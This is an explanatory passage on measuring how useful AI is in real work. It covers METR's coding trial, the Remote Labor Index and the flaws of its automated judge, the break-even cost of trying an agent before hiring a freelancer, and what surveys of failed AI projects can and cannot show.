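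METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The models had done well on coding benchmarks, and the programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had sped them up.

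Coding agents have improved so much since then that the 19 percent no longer applies, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask users whether a tool works.

### The Remote Labor Index

One response to weak benchmarks is to make the test more like a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including 3D models, advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the site Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the professional's.

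In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for the newer model in November.

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the center also gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it accepted them. As with Copilot, the score measures the whole system, not just the model.

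The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. Its scores for two newer models were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 18.8 percent, while people gave them 6.3 and 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs came with a convincing picture made by an image generator, but the 3D model was crude, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

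The human judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but most early submissions were obvious failures. If each judge accepted 4 percent of the work, two of them would agree 92.3 percent of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.27. Mazeika and colleagues decide each case by majority vote, and they expect agreement to fall as the work improves and becomes harder to judge.

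No published study appears to link a model's score on the index to what clients pay, how often they complain or whether they hire it again. The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. The judges could also compare the model's work with the professional's finished version, which a real client would not have.

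A simple calculation shows why the score alone cannot tell a client whether to use an agent. Suppose the client tries an agent first, checks the result and hires a freelancer if it is not good enough. This saves money if

$$s F > A + C,$$

where $s$ is the agent's success rate, $F$ the freelancer's price, $A$ the cost of the agent and $C$ the cost of checking. The center allowed most models $50 per project and Fable 5 $150. At $60 an hour, the judges' average of 11 minutes would cost about $11. For the median $200 project, a $50 agent pays off above a success rate of about 31 percent, but a $150 agent needs about 81 percent. For a project at the average price of $633, even the $150 agent needs only about 25 percent. A score of 41.3 percent is therefore good enough for some jobs and not for others.

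A client cannot easily predict which jobs will go well. The center found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, yet failed at tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

### Surveys of failed projects

People often cite RAND, a US research institute, for the claim that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail. Its 2024 report took that figure from earlier estimates rather than measuring it. For the report, RAND interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. Most were not managers, which may be one reason they so often blamed management.

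*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on a review of about 300 publicly described projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. It reported that 60 percent of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into production, which is a quarter of those that ran a pilot. The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail comes from this report, but the 95 percent is a share of all the organisations, including many that never ran a pilot.

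The report also counted a system as a success only if it had a lasting, measurable effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved staff an hour a week without changing the accounts could count as a failure. General chatbots did better, with about 40 percent of organisations reporting that they had deployed one.

Neither survey recorded how the systems had performed in tests before the pilot. A project that failed because its budget ran out counts the same as one whose model stopped working, so these figures cannot show whether better testing would have helped.

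### Readiness levels and results in use

No study in this section recorded a system's formal readiness level before release and then followed the system afterwards. Such a study may exist, but the medical reviews that assigned levels did not follow individual models, and the defence studies measured cost and delay, not performance in service.

Assigning levels afterwards does not fill the gap, because the two versions of Epic's alert would have received the same rating even though the second was clearly better on the same patients. Before outside researchers examined them, the evidence for each was little more than the developer's own tests, which would put both at about level 4 or 5 on Fleuren's scale for clinical models. Once hospitals used them in routine care, both would have been at level 9.

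A study of whether readiness level predicts later performance would need about 85 systems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, assuming perfectly reliable ratings. If one rater assigns the levels with a reliability of 0.47, as in the better of the rater studies, the observed correlation would shrink to about 0.21 and the study would need about 183 systems.

Hospitals and armies would struggle to collect that many comparable cases. A company that tests dozens of models a year in online experiments could collect them by recording each model's level before its experiment begins. Booking.com's 150 models would have been nearly enough if the sample had included the company's failures.
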